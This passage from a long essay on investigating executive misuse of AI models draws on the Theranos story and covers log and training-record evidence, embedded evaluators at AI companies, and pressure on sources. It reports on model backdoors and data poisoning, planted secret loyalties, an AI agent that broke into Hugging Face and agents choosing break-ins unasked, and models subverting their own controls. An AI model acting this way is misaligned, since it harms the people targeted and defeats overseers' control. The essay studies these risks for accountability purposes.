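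None of this helps with a model that customers never use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most serious risks may arise during internal deployment, long before release. Apollo, which tests models for deception, was thinking of models that escape their developers' control, but the argument also applies to developers who misuse their models.

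### Logs, training records, messages and copies

In the covert-use case, the regulator's mail server might hold traces of a break-in, but they wouldn't show that a model was responsible or whose model it was. A reporter needs the company's own records to establish that, and each kind of record proves less than it first appears to.

A usage log records which account used which model and when, and sometimes what the user asked for. An entry might show an executive's account telling an unreleased model to get into a particular mail server. It wouldn't show who gave the instruction, because an assistant may know the password, and an AI agent may work under the account of whoever started it. The request might also have been legitimate, because companies test their models' hacking skills on imitation systems. An engineer who didn't know the server was a copy would find the log alarming. Someone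 with administrator rights could also have added or deleted entries.

A missing usage log matters only if another record shows that the model was running. In the unlocked-model case, a reporter would want to compare the empty log with computing records, which show chip activity. Even then, there may be a good explanation. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving outside testers models with fewer safeguards and, where they needed it, retaining none of their data. An account with both features therefore does not prove misconduct, and the reporter has to find out who used it and whether the people responsible for safety knew.

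Training records show what data went into a model, how the company graded its answers, and which earlier version it was built from. They would be the best evidence of a planted loyalty, but they are easy to misread. Researchers deliberately plant hidden loyalties in models to study them, as the *AuditBench* team did, so an engineer who finds a file of examples teaching a model to favour the chief executive may have found a safety experiment. A reporter would need to confirm that the company trained its released model on that file.

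The incriminating part of the records may also be tiny. Souly, Rando, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 documents were enough to make models of very different sizes produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. Those documents made up about 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. A loyalty is much more complicated than gibberish and would probably take more examples, but someone searching the records without a file name or a date could easily miss them.

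Internal messages are the easiest evidence to understand and perhaps the easiest to fake, now that any chatbot can imitate an executive's style. Emails can be easier to verify because many mail servers add a cryptographic signature to the messages they send. Anyone with the original file can use the signature to check which server sent the email and whether anybody has altered the signed parts since. In 2022, two security experts examined a copy of the data from Hunter Biden's laptop for The Washington Post and used these signatures to verify nearly 22,000 of about 129,000 emails. Messages in chat tools such as Slack don't carry these signatures, and neither do screenshots of emails.

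In 2004 CBS News broadcast memos about George W. Bush's National Guard service when it had only copies, not the originals. Its source had lied about where he got them. Twelve days later the network conceded that it couldn't prove the memos were genuine, and most of the public discussion from then on was about CBS.

A copy of the model would let experts test it for as long as they liked. It would also be the most dangerous thing a source could take, both because of the legal risk and because the copy might spread. Testing would show what the model does, but not who trained it that way or who used it. A reporter could instead ask for the file's hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from the file's contents. Any change to the file changes the hash, so if a court or regulator later obtains the model, the hash will show whether it is the one the source described.

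A reporter can test a source's access to logs much as Erika Cheung used control samples at Theranos, by checking a result that is already known. The reporter sends an unusual request to the company's public product at a known minute, then asks the source what the log shows for that minute. A correct answer means the source can see real logs, though it can't prove that any other entry is genuine. The method works only if the public product and the internal model share a logging system. A lawyer should approve it beforehand, because the source would be looking up a customer's data.

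The most convincing check is against a record that somebody outside the company made for another purpose. If the company's log shows an attack between 2:10 and 2:40 one night, and the regulator's server recorded strange log-ins during the same half hour, anyone who forged the log would have needed to know about those log-ins. A reporter should keep the exact times out of early conversations with the regulator, so that its staff find the match without help.

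### Experts who could judge the evidence

Timothy Hamill did not need to enter Theranos's laboratory to tell Carreyrou that frequently diluting samples was poor practice. Independent researchers could likewise help a reporter check claims about an AI model from outside the lab. They can repeat a test on a released model in an afternoon, as Golbeck and Willison did, or read a log and say whether it could come from an ordinary safety exercise.

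Experts assessing a frontier model would have less agreed science to rely on than Hamill did. In September 2026 the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful models might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but Cotra points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests. The science of detecting secret loyalties is at least as immature. Two competent experts could disagree about the same answers, so a reporter should consult several and print any disagreement.

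A reporter also has to ask about experts' financial ties. Many of the people best able to judge a frontier model have worked for one of the AI companies, own its shares or take its research grants, and others work for a rival. Carreyrou told readers that Phyllis Gardner's husband owned Theranos shares, and a reporter covering AI could disclose sources' interests in the same way.

An insider may need to consult an expert before calling a reporter. The AI Whistleblower Initiative runs a service for this called Third Opinion. An insider submits a question through an anonymous channel, leaving out anything confidential, and the staff find independent experts and pass back their answers. The engineer who noticed an account without logs could ask whether a company might have a good reason to run a model without refusals and keep no record of its use. An expert might reply that outside testers sometimes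 get such an arrangement, and that the engineer should find out whether the safety team approved it.

This could stop a bad story early or give a nervous engineer the confidence to pursue a good one. But the experts can only judge the question they receive. The engineer may have had to leave out the detail that would settle the matter, and the service gives the experts no way to check the engineer's facts.

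### Assessors inside the companies

An embedded assessor, an outside evaluator with staff-like access inside an AI company, could in principle examine internal records that a reporter can't. The idea spread quickly in September 2026, after the OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing such assessors in the leading AI companies. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026).

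Outside testers had previously worked under much tighter terms. According to contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, they needed the company's written approval before publishing anything, and an unreleased model's outputs were confidential. A tester who caught such a model serving the chief executive would have needed the company's permission to tell anyone.

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. Anthropic gave up any veto over what METR publishes. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic may demand cuts only in narrow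 categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, model architecture and communications with its lawyers. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut is justified. IT之家 reports that Anthropic doesn't pay METR for the work, and that METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees.

Three weeks later, METR published its first high-access assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which describes a wider right to make cuts. The evaluators say that Anthropic could remove any non-public information. The company removed most of the evidence they had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up its research, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing, but readers had to take many of its reasons on trust.

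The written terms of a review don't predict very well how much a company will cut from it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an older arrangement that let Anthropic block the whole review, but Anthropic removed nothing. However, the review relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, so the reviewers had seen less that was worth hiding.

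Access let METR find something that no outsider could have found. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up that AI gave its research as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company was less certain in a private version, where its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought that they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

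Carreyrou needed leaked emails to compare what Theranos said in public with what its managers wrote in private. METR's staff made a similar comparison at an AI company's invitation. The difference they found was small, and nobody had lied.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors, each with a limited subject. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month investigation by six people into whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the plans in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models as they train. The nonprofit laboratory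 Transluce has six weeks from early December to judge OpenAI's tests for faults such as deception. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's, although Altman had promised such access in September.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Transluce may not publish any results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had also published principles in September that gave it time to fix a problem before assessors made it public. That delay is sensible for a security hole, but it would give an executive who had misused a model time to alter the logs.

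The covert-use case involves an internal model, so the ban on publishing results about such models would keep Transluce's findings from the public. But Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can raise concerns with that committee directly. The executives would want to hide the covert use from their directors, so this channel might do more good than a published report, provided that the committee is independent of the executives.

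Employees face more obstacles to sharing information with an outside assessor at OpenAI than at Anthropic. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on risk. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An engineer with suspicions about the chief executive would be foolish to take them to Apollo. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can see OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI responded that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to talk to more people, and that it expects its relationships with them to deepen.

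Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Transluce will also report which requests for access OpenAI turned down. A reporter should read the reports of these refusals first. OpenAI may have refused only to protect a trade secret, but the reporter will know what to ask former employees about.

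A bigger difficulty is that none of the assessors' published plans mentions what executives do with models. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines its target as models that covertly subvert their developers in pursuit of goals nobody intended. A model secretly loyal to the chief executive might be doing what its most powerful developer intended. Apollo's tests could still detect such a model by accident, since both kinds of model have to conceal their reasoning. Assessors can also handle the relevant records, since METR read thousands of logs when it helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. But Apollo proposes to check the safety claims a company makes, so it would have no claim to check about executives if the company had made none.

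A company could easily make a testable claim, for example that nobody, including the chief executive, can use an internal model without leaving a record. An assessor could test this by comparing the computing records with the usage logs and asking about every gap. If a company refused to make such a claim, a reporter could fairly ask why.

### Evidence of what a leader intended

Even if an assessor or a well-placed source establishes that a model slanted its answers or entered a mail server, the executive can still say that it was an accident. This defence is stronger than it was for Holmes because an AI agent, unlike the Edison, can do things that nobody asked for, as OpenAI's model did at Hugging Face.

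In the secret-loyalty case, the defence would be that the model had picked up its bias from the internet or from its own reasoning about who owned it, as Grok 4 apparently did. A reporter needs evidence that a person asked for the change to rebut this. A message ordering it would be best. An engineer who carried out the order could also testify to it, but would be admitting a part in the scheme. Weaker evidence might include a training file whose creator had no ordinary reason to make it, or an instruction to keep the safety team away from one stage of training.

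The unlocked model exists because the chief executive ordered it, so the order is probably not in dispute, and the reason for it matters more. If the chief executive told the security staff that the exemption was for productivity, and told the board nothing, a reporter can compare the stated reason with how the model was used. Without usage records, the reporter may have only the witnesses who objected at the time and the answers they got. Their accounts could show concealment from the board, which is serious in itself, but they couldn't show what the chief executive did with the model.

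In the covert-use case, the wording of the request matters most. An executive might have told an agent to break into the regulator's email, or might have asked it to find out what the regulator was planning, with the agent choosing the break-in itself. A reporter could tell which happened from the usage log if it kept the full text. A summary or a list of times would be much less useful. If the text is gone, the executive's next steps are the best remaining evidence. An executive who had not wanted the break-in would presumably have stopped the agent and told the security team on seeing private messages in its report. If the executive asked for the following week's messages instead, the claim that the agent had acted alone would be very hard to believe.

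## How Theranos tried to stop the story, and what an AI company could do

A reporter who has such evidence still has to put the accusation to the executive before publishing it, and report the answer. This practice, called the right of reply, gives the subject time to act. Theranos had more than five months between Carreyrou's first interview requests and his first article, and used them to pressure his sources, then the Journal, and finally the Journal's owner.

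Theranos employees already knew that talking could be risky. Carreyrou told Ritholtz that Holmes had sued former employees as early as 2007, accusing them of stealing trade secrets. Shultz recalls in Boston College's *Theranos Whistleblower Shares His Story* that when the company sued one group of them, it emailed the whole staff about the case "so that we knew that we could get sued".

David Boies, Theranos's outside lawyer, was one of the most famous litigators in America. His firm had beaten Richard Fuisz in the patent case and taken its fee in Theranos shares, worth about $5 million by Carreyrou's account. Carreyrou calls this a huge conflict of interest. The firm stood to lose money if the story came out, though that doesn't prove the shares influenced anything it did.

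### Shultz and Cheung

In June 2015, Tyler Shultz visited his grandfather, George Shultz, at his house near the Stanford campus. Two lawyers from Boies's firm were already there, out of sight. Smith reports that they had told George they wanted Tyler to sign a nondisclosure agreement, but the papers they produced went much further.

Smith describes documents that would have retracted what Tyler had said, while Carreyrou describes a sworn affidavit in which Tyler would admit talking to the Journal, recount what he had told it and name its other sources. A retraction would have let Theranos tell the paper that one of its sources had withdrawn his account, and an affidavit could have led the company to the other sources. Tyler refused to sign. The argument grew so heated that his grandfather asked the lawyers to leave, and Holmes confirmed at her trial that the grandfather had told her how angry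 he was, according to Bloomberg's *Holmes Says She Edited Misleading Walgreens Report*.

Even so, George Shultz stayed on Holmes's side. Michigan Public reports that Tyler kept telling his grandfather he could still lead the other directors out, but George wouldn't listen. By late 2016 the two communicated mainly through lawyers. Tyler had missed his grandfather's 95th birthday party, which Holmes attended, according to the Journal article quoted by SFist.

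The demands for a signature went on for three or four months. Carreyrou says that Mike Brille, another lawyer at Boies's firm, threatened to bankrupt the whole family if Tyler didn't sign. Theranos does not appear to have sued Tyler, since Carreyrou and Smith both describe threats of lawsuits but neither describes a suit by the company against him. The family apparently spent more than $400,000 responding to the threats.

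In California, a source who is sued over speech on a public issue can ask a judge to dismiss the case early and make the company pay the legal fees. That protection doesn't help while the company is only threatening to sue.

Erika Cheung received a letter from Boies three days after his meeting at the Journal. She had left Theranos more than a year before and was working late at a new company. Theranos's head of human resources had been leaving her increasingly frantic messages that day, and then a colleague told her that a man was waiting outside. He had sat in a car all day to hand her the letter, according to BNN Bloomberg (2021). It accused her of stealing trade secrets and defaming Theranos, and threatened a lawsuit unless she met Boies's lawyers by a deadline.

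The address on the envelope frightened Cheung more than the letter did. It was that of a colleague's house in East Palo Alto, where she had been staying for less than two weeks. Only the colleague knew she was there, according to Business Insider's *From private investigators to a 5-hour meeting with superstar lawyer David Boies* (2018). Cheung stayed indoors all weekend with the blinds closed and called Carreyrou on Monday morning. He tried to think of an innocent explanation and concluded somebody must have followed her.

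At Holmes's trial, prosecutors showed her invoices for the $150,000 Theranos had paid two private investigators to follow Cheung and Shultz, according to Fox Business' *The Elizabeth Holmes trial*. Rosendorff, the former lab director, also believed someone was following him. Carreyrou started checking the street when he left his Brooklyn apartment, but never found out whether anyone was watching him.

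Holmes denied threatening Cheung or retaliating against her, and testified that she had "followed up with her to stop her from disclosing trade secrets", as Courthouse News reported. That could explain why Theranos wrote to Cheung, since a company with real secrets may write to a former employee who is giving them away, and may want to know who else is doing it. But making Shultz take back what he had said would have protected no secret. And the man delivered Cheung's letter at her office, so he didn't need the home address on it. A clerk may have copied the address from an investigator's report without thinking, but it still showed Cheung that Theranos knew where she lived.

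### Five hours at the Journal

Meanwhile, Carreyrou was asking to interview Holmes and tour the lab. An outside public relations man put him off for about two months, according to *When pursuing investigative pieces, Wall Street Journal reporter suggests getting legal advice* (Burns, 2018). Holmes was often on television in those months, so she evidently had time for journalists. Carreyrou insisted on a meeting.

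On June 23, 2015, seven people came to the Journal's office in New York. Four were lawyers, including Boies and the general counsel, Heather King. Two others were a public relations person and a founder of Fusion GPS, a firm that researches its clients' opponents. The seventh, Daniel Young, was the only Theranos executive there who could answer questions about blood tests. Carreyrou brought his editor, Mike Siconolfi, and the newspaper's lawyer, Jason Conti.

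Carreyrou had sent his questions in advance. When he asked how many of the roughly 250 tests on the menu Theranos ran with its own technology, the visitors said that was a trade secret. They said the same when he asked whether it used machines from companies like Siemens for any of them. He asked how modifying another company's machine could be a trade secret, since it meant inventing nothing new, and got no further. The meeting lasted five hours, and he compared it to the Theatre of the Absurd.

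A way of modifying a Siemens machine could be a trade secret, so Carreyrou's objection was a little hasty. But Theranos had told the public that its device was revolutionary, and it could have said how many tests it ran on the device without revealing anything Quest or LabCorp could copy. The refusals couldn't prove that Rosendorff was right, but they showed Siconolfi and Conti which questions the company least wanted to answer.

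Two letters followed. The first hinted that Theranos would sue unless the Journal returned or destroyed the trade secrets Carreyrou had supposedly gathered. The second, which came a few days later and ran to about 26 pages, attacked his integrity, portrayed him as a rogue reporter whom the paper should disown, and said outright that Theranos would sue if he continued.

Such a letter can make even a recipient who has done nothing wrong doubt himself. Ritholtz got a three-page one from Boies's firm in 2018, after he reviewed Carreyrou's book. He recalls thinking at first that he had made a terrible mistake. Then he went back through the book and found that everything in his column had come from it. Carreyrou had no published book to check his reporting against, and was working from notes of conversations with frightened people, some of whom had stopped returning his calls.

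### Holmes's appeals to Rupert Murdoch

Rupert Murdoch was executive chairman of News Corp, which owns the Journal, and had invested $125 million in Theranos. Holmes tried at least three times to interest him in the story. In the summer of 2015 she invited him to Theranos's offices and told him that Carreyrou had gathered false information that would do great damage. Murdoch answered that he trusted the paper's editors. On September 8 she wrote to him that she would want to "be in the loop" if she were in his position, and sent him what she called the complete set of materials. She met him alone in his office on September 30, and the Journal published the article two weeks later.

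Carreyrou is the main source for what Murdoch said, and he was working for Murdoch's newspaper at the time, so he had some reason to portray him favorably. But Holmes admitted the appeals under oath, and Murdoch did let the story run. Murdoch later sold his shares back to Theranos for one dollar, which let him use the loss to reduce his taxes. He also received $4 million after the company settled with a different investor, but by Carreyrou's calculation he still lost $121 million.

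The Journal was lucky that Murdoch didn't ask an editor to wait a few months, because no law would have stopped him. An owner who was less wealthy, or less used to angry phone calls, might have asked.

Holmes told the jury in November 2021 that her company's handling of the Journal "was a disaster" and that "we totally messed it up", but she still said she had wanted to protect trade secrets. Carpenter (2021), in *Elizabeth Holmes concedes mistakes—to a point*, notes that she expressed regret about how she had handled the Journal without owning up to the effect of attacking accurate reporting. The criticism is fair, because "disaster" could describe either a campaign that was wrong or one that merely failed.

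### What the right of reply cost the doctors

Theranos asked for details of the doctors and patients in the story, and of the patients' test results, so that it could respond. The request was reasonable, because the company could hardly explain a strange potassium result without knowing whose it was. Carreyrou supplied the information.

Balwani then flew to Phoenix and visited the doctors who had spoken on the record. Two of them, from the same practice, signed statements Theranos had prepared that essentially took back what they had told the Journal. Their colleague Dr. Stewart was away that week. By the time Balwani came back to see her, Carreyrou had reached her and she knew what to expect. Balwani told her that the company would smear her if her name appeared in the story, but she refused to sign.

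A reporter should warn every named source before sending any details to the company, because a surprise visit is very different from an expected one, even if Stewart may simply have been braver than her colleagues. The reporter should tell sources what the company will learn and when, and that its representatives may turn up with a document. Sources can also confirm their accounts in writing beforehand. If one of them later signs a retraction, the reporter can compare the two statements and ask what changed.

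Carreyrou could have avoided all this by telling Theranos nothing about his reporting, but the article would have been worse. King's replies added a real statistical objection to the patients' stories and one of the article's strongest facts, her confirmation that the Edison had disagreed with other machines. A company also finds it harder to claim that a newspaper acted recklessly when the newspaper has asked it for any corrections.

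### Why the story survived

Siconolfi had spent three decades at the Journal and liked hard stories. Carreyrou praises him for giving reporters a lot of freedom, but it mattered more that he kept his nerve when he read a letter calling his reporter dishonest.

Within weeks of first reaching Rosendorff, Carreyrou had told Conti about the story and about the pressure on his source. He advises other reporters to tell their lawyers early too. A lawyer who has followed the evidence as it came in can tell a serious legal complaint from 26 pages of bluster. If the lawyer first sees a difficult story the day before publication, they will naturally want to delay it. Conti had also sat through the five-hour meeting and heard for himself how the company answered questions.

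Carreyrou's greatest fear was that the pressure would destroy what he called the "scaffolding of reporting" under the story. Two doctors did recant, and several sources went quiet. The story survived partly because Shultz and Stewart refused to sign, and partly because Carreyrou had more evidence than he needed. He didn't depend on any single former employee, and his evidence included Balwani's emails, which intimidation couldn't change.

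The campaign didn't win over all of Theranos's staff either. Two days after the first article, Holmes and Balwani led a company meeting in a chant that combined an obscenity with Carreyrou's name. Employees told Carreyrou that at least half of the audience hadn't joined in. He would need dissenting employees as sources for the months of reporting that followed.

### Dismissals and leak investigations at OpenAI

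The best-documented recent cases of AI companies putting pressure on insiders and critics concern OpenAI, and involve dismissals, searches of staff messages and subpoenas. Nobody has shown that an AI company hired investigators to follow a newspaper's source or threatened to ruin a source's family.

Woo and Palazzolo reported that OpenAI fired two researchers in 2024 for allegedly leaking information. One was Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety. It was not clear what they had leaked.

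A larger dispute began on October 1, 2026, when the Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety team. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026). OpenAI told AFP that its investigation had confirmed that three people "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, 2026).

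Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. He says OpenAI told him verbally, but not in writing, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

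A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They say they followed company norms at the time, while OpenAI was still writing its rules for the investigation. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable to human monitors. He says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

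OpenAI accused Wang, unlike the other two, of getting into an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting and that she had asked the IT department to remove it, but it didn't. She also says that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes. All three deny being the source of an article in The Information about the difficulty of monitoring OpenAI's Astra model.

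OpenAI told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct. It also said publicly that it had uncovered "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns, according to KSL's *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy*. OpenAI gave no specifics. Outsiders can't tell from the public evidence who is right, because an employer may have good legal reasons to keep the details of a dismissal private, and three people who have lost their jobs may leave out what embarrasses them.

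The dismissals may affect colleagues in the same way whoever is right. Employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure what to avoid, and the cautious ones will probably avoid more than the company intended. The letter asks OpenAI to clearly set out how staff may work with outside safety groups and to keep its promise to embed outside assessors. It also expresses a fear that the company would use the dismissals to end or restrict its work with METR, which was among the four assessors OpenAI named in November, each with a limited subject.

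None of the three accused a leader of misusing a model, and the outsiders involved were evaluators OpenAI had invited. An engineer thinking of calling a newspaper would expect even less tolerance. Still, three weeks before the dismissals, Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI gave its staff far more freedom to criticise than Theranos did, but staff have much less freedom to share facts about particular events, which a reporter needs to investigate an executive.

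AI companies do have reason to worry about spies. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal chats and read what employees wrote about their latest technology, according to Heise's *Attackers were able to read internal chats at OpenAI*, which draws on a New York Times report. The intruder didn't reach the technology itself, and OpenAI assumed the intruder was a private individual. Some employees worried that China could get in the same way. Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI later fired over the alleged leak, has written at length about Chinese espionage.

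A company that ignored this danger would be irresponsible, so a leak investigation alone is no sign of guilt. But a security team looking for a spy would search the same records and ask the same questions as an executive looking for a whistleblower, so employees could not easily tell which kind of search was under way.

### Subpoenas to critics

In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, legal demands for documents or testimony, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The subpoenas were part of its court battle with Elon Musk.

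A sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to Nathan Calvin at dinnertime. Calvin was the general counsel of Encode, which had three full-time employees and had worked on SB 53, the California law that protects some AI whistleblowers. The subpoena asked about Musk's links to Encode, though Calvin says there were none. It also asked for all documents and communications about SB 53 or its effect on OpenAI. Mowshowitz reproduces all nine requests in *OpenAI #15*. He is a fierce critic of the company, but he concedes that its request about donations from Musk was reasonable. He says the one about SB 53 was not, and that is hard to dispute.

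Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had entered the case by filing a brief supporting Musk, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was paying for this. He said that it is routine to subpoena an outside group that takes part in a lawsuit, and that lawyers ask broadly at first because they expect to negotiate. He also said that process servers had called ahead and that OpenAI had not opposed the bill. Calvin's lawyers objected to the demand for his private communications, and he says they never got a reply.

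Kwon's explanation covers the questions about Musk fairly well. It is weaker in the case of Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, who says neither he nor his organisation was involved in the lawsuit. The Decoder reports that OpenAI demanded his communications with journalists, lawmakers and former OpenAI employees. Kwon answered that the group had campaigned alongside Musk against OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company.

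Johnston avoided handing over everything. But when he then tried to buy legal insurance, every insurer turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*. The same treatment could put a small newsroom without the Journal's lawyers in serious trouble.

Johnston's case should also worry reporters because California's shield law doesn't protect a nonprofit that introduced a source to a journalist. A company already in a lawsuit can try to get the source's name from the nonprofit's emails. Groups that advise insiders should therefore keep as few records of those conversations as they lawfully can, and should get legal advice before deleting anything once a subpoena looks likely.

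### A richer company with its own models

Theranos was worth $9 billion at its peak. Johnston put the value of OpenAI's new for-profit enterprise at $500 billion in October 2025, more than 50 times as much. Theranos already had enough money to frighten everyone it wanted to, so the extra money would mainly let a richer company keep up the pressure for longer and pursue more people at once.

AI models could also lower the cost of legal threats. Samuel Hammond, a policy researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, warns that OpenAI will soon have exclusive access to "fleets" of AI lawyers that can work on long tasks. He fears that computing power could come to decide who wins in the justice system. Boies's firm had to pay people to write 26 pages, but an AI lawyer could write a different 26 pages to every former employee. Recipients could use AI models to read the letters, which should make a first legal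 opinion much cheaper than Shultz's was. But they would have only the models on sale to the public, and a frightened person would probably still want a human lawyer.

A company can also use its models to look for the source. In February 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* described such a system, citing a report in The Information that relied on one person familiar with the matter. When a news article about OpenAI's internal affairs appears, the security team gives the text to a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. The model finds files or channels containing the published information and lists who had access to them. It isn't clear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

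An example with invented numbers shows why the method could work. Suppose a company has 4,000 employees and an article contains three confidential facts, each from a different file that 200 employees, or 5 percent, have opened. If those groups overlap only by chance, the expected number of employees who have opened all three files is 4,000 × 0.05³, or 0.5, so a source who had opened all three would stand out. Colleagues on the same team tend to open the same files, so the search might instead produce a list of 20 people, which is still short enough for a company's investigators to work through.

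The search can also implicate the wrong person. A source who heard all three facts over lunch would leave no trace, while an innocent colleague who had opened the files would look guilty. A reporter who takes each fact from a different source makes the real sources harder to find, but the company could still blame someone innocent. Reporters can also help by printing facts that circulated widely and leaving out exact wording and unusual figures, which can identify a single version of a document. Sources should avoid opening files they don't need for their work and never contact a reporter from a company laptop or account.

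The reporter's questions are as useful to such a system as the finished article, and the company receives them earlier. Theranos came to suspect Shultz within weeks without any such software. A reporter who sends an AI company detailed questions should assume that a model will compare every phrase with the staff's messages that afternoon.

### When the questions arrive

An executive can also learn from a reporter's detailed questions which records are dangerous. Theranos deleted an awkward sentence from its website while Carreyrou was still reporting, and later made its laboratory database impossible to recover. To erase evidence, an executive who controls an AI company's usage logs might only need to shorten how long the company keeps them. In the secret-loyalty case, the company could replace the model overnight with a version that treats every supplier fairly. Customers who repeated the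 reporter's test would then get unbiased answers.

The reporter therefore has to finish testing, including any repeat tests by an independent researcher, before asking the company for comment. In the covert-use case, the regulator should copy its mail server's records before the company learns of the investigation.

Logs inside the company are harder to protect. A source with lawful access could calculate a hash, or digital fingerprint, of a completed day's log and leave it with a lawyer. A court could later use the hash, which doesn't disclose the log's contents, to check whether anyone had altered the file since. The hash can't restore deleted entries or detect changes made before the source calculated it.

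American courts expect a company to preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably anticipates a lawsuit. A company that threatens to sue a newspaper plainly anticipates one, so an executive who sends a letter like Boies's and then deletes the logs will find it much harder to explain the deletion. The duty doesn't prevent long fights over evidence. In July 2026 The New York Times, the New York Daily News and 15 other media organisations asked a federal court to penalise OpenAI for allegedly withholding evidence in their lawsuits against it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026). This is an accusation by OpenAI's opponents, but a reporter would lack the court orders and expensive lawyers that help them get at the records.

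Because of those lawsuits, an AI company could also dismiss the Times's reporting as an attack on a company it was suing, much as Theranos called its former employees disgruntled. The Journal has the opposite problem, since News Corp earns money by licensing its papers' articles to OpenAI. Either paper could still report honestly, but it would have to tell readers about the connection, and its editors would need the independence that Siconolfi had when Holmes was three floors above.

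It is harder to say how long the company should have to answer. Carreyrou asked for an interview for months, which gave Theranos time to explain itself but also to pressure doctors. With an AI company, a reporter could ask for a general interview early and hold back details that point to a person or a log until the evidence is safe. The company might then get a week or two to answer the specific allegations, or longer if it could show that it needed more time for a technical check. Some executives would use even a week to pressure sources or destroy evidence. But the explanation might be innocent, such as an authorised test on a copy of the regulator's server, and the company's engineers would need time to find the records that prove it.

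## How the articles led to consequences at Theranos

Theranos failed to stop the story, but it kept testing patients for almost a year after the Journal published it. CMS, the laboratory regulator, then forced the company out of the testing business. Inspectors from CMS and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had arrived at Theranos before the first article came out.

| Date | Event | Time from the first article |
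|---|---|---|
| August 25, 2015 | The FDA begins a surprise inspection | 7 weeks before |
| September 2015 | Erika Cheung complains to CMS, and its inspectors arrive | About a month before |
| January 25, 2016 | CMS tells Theranos that its lab puts patients in "immediate jeopardy" | 3 months after |
| June 2016 | Walgreens ends the partnership | 8 months after |
| July 7, 2016 | CMS revokes the lab's certificate and bans Holmes from the business | Nearly 9 months after |
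| October 5, 2016 | Theranos closes all its labs | Nearly 12 months after |
| March 14, 2018 | The SEC charges Theranos, Holmes and Balwani with fraud | 29 months after |
| June 14, 2018 | Federal prosecutors charge Holmes and Balwani | 32 months after |
| January 2022 | A jury convicts Holmes | More than 6 years after |

### Complaints and inspections before the first article

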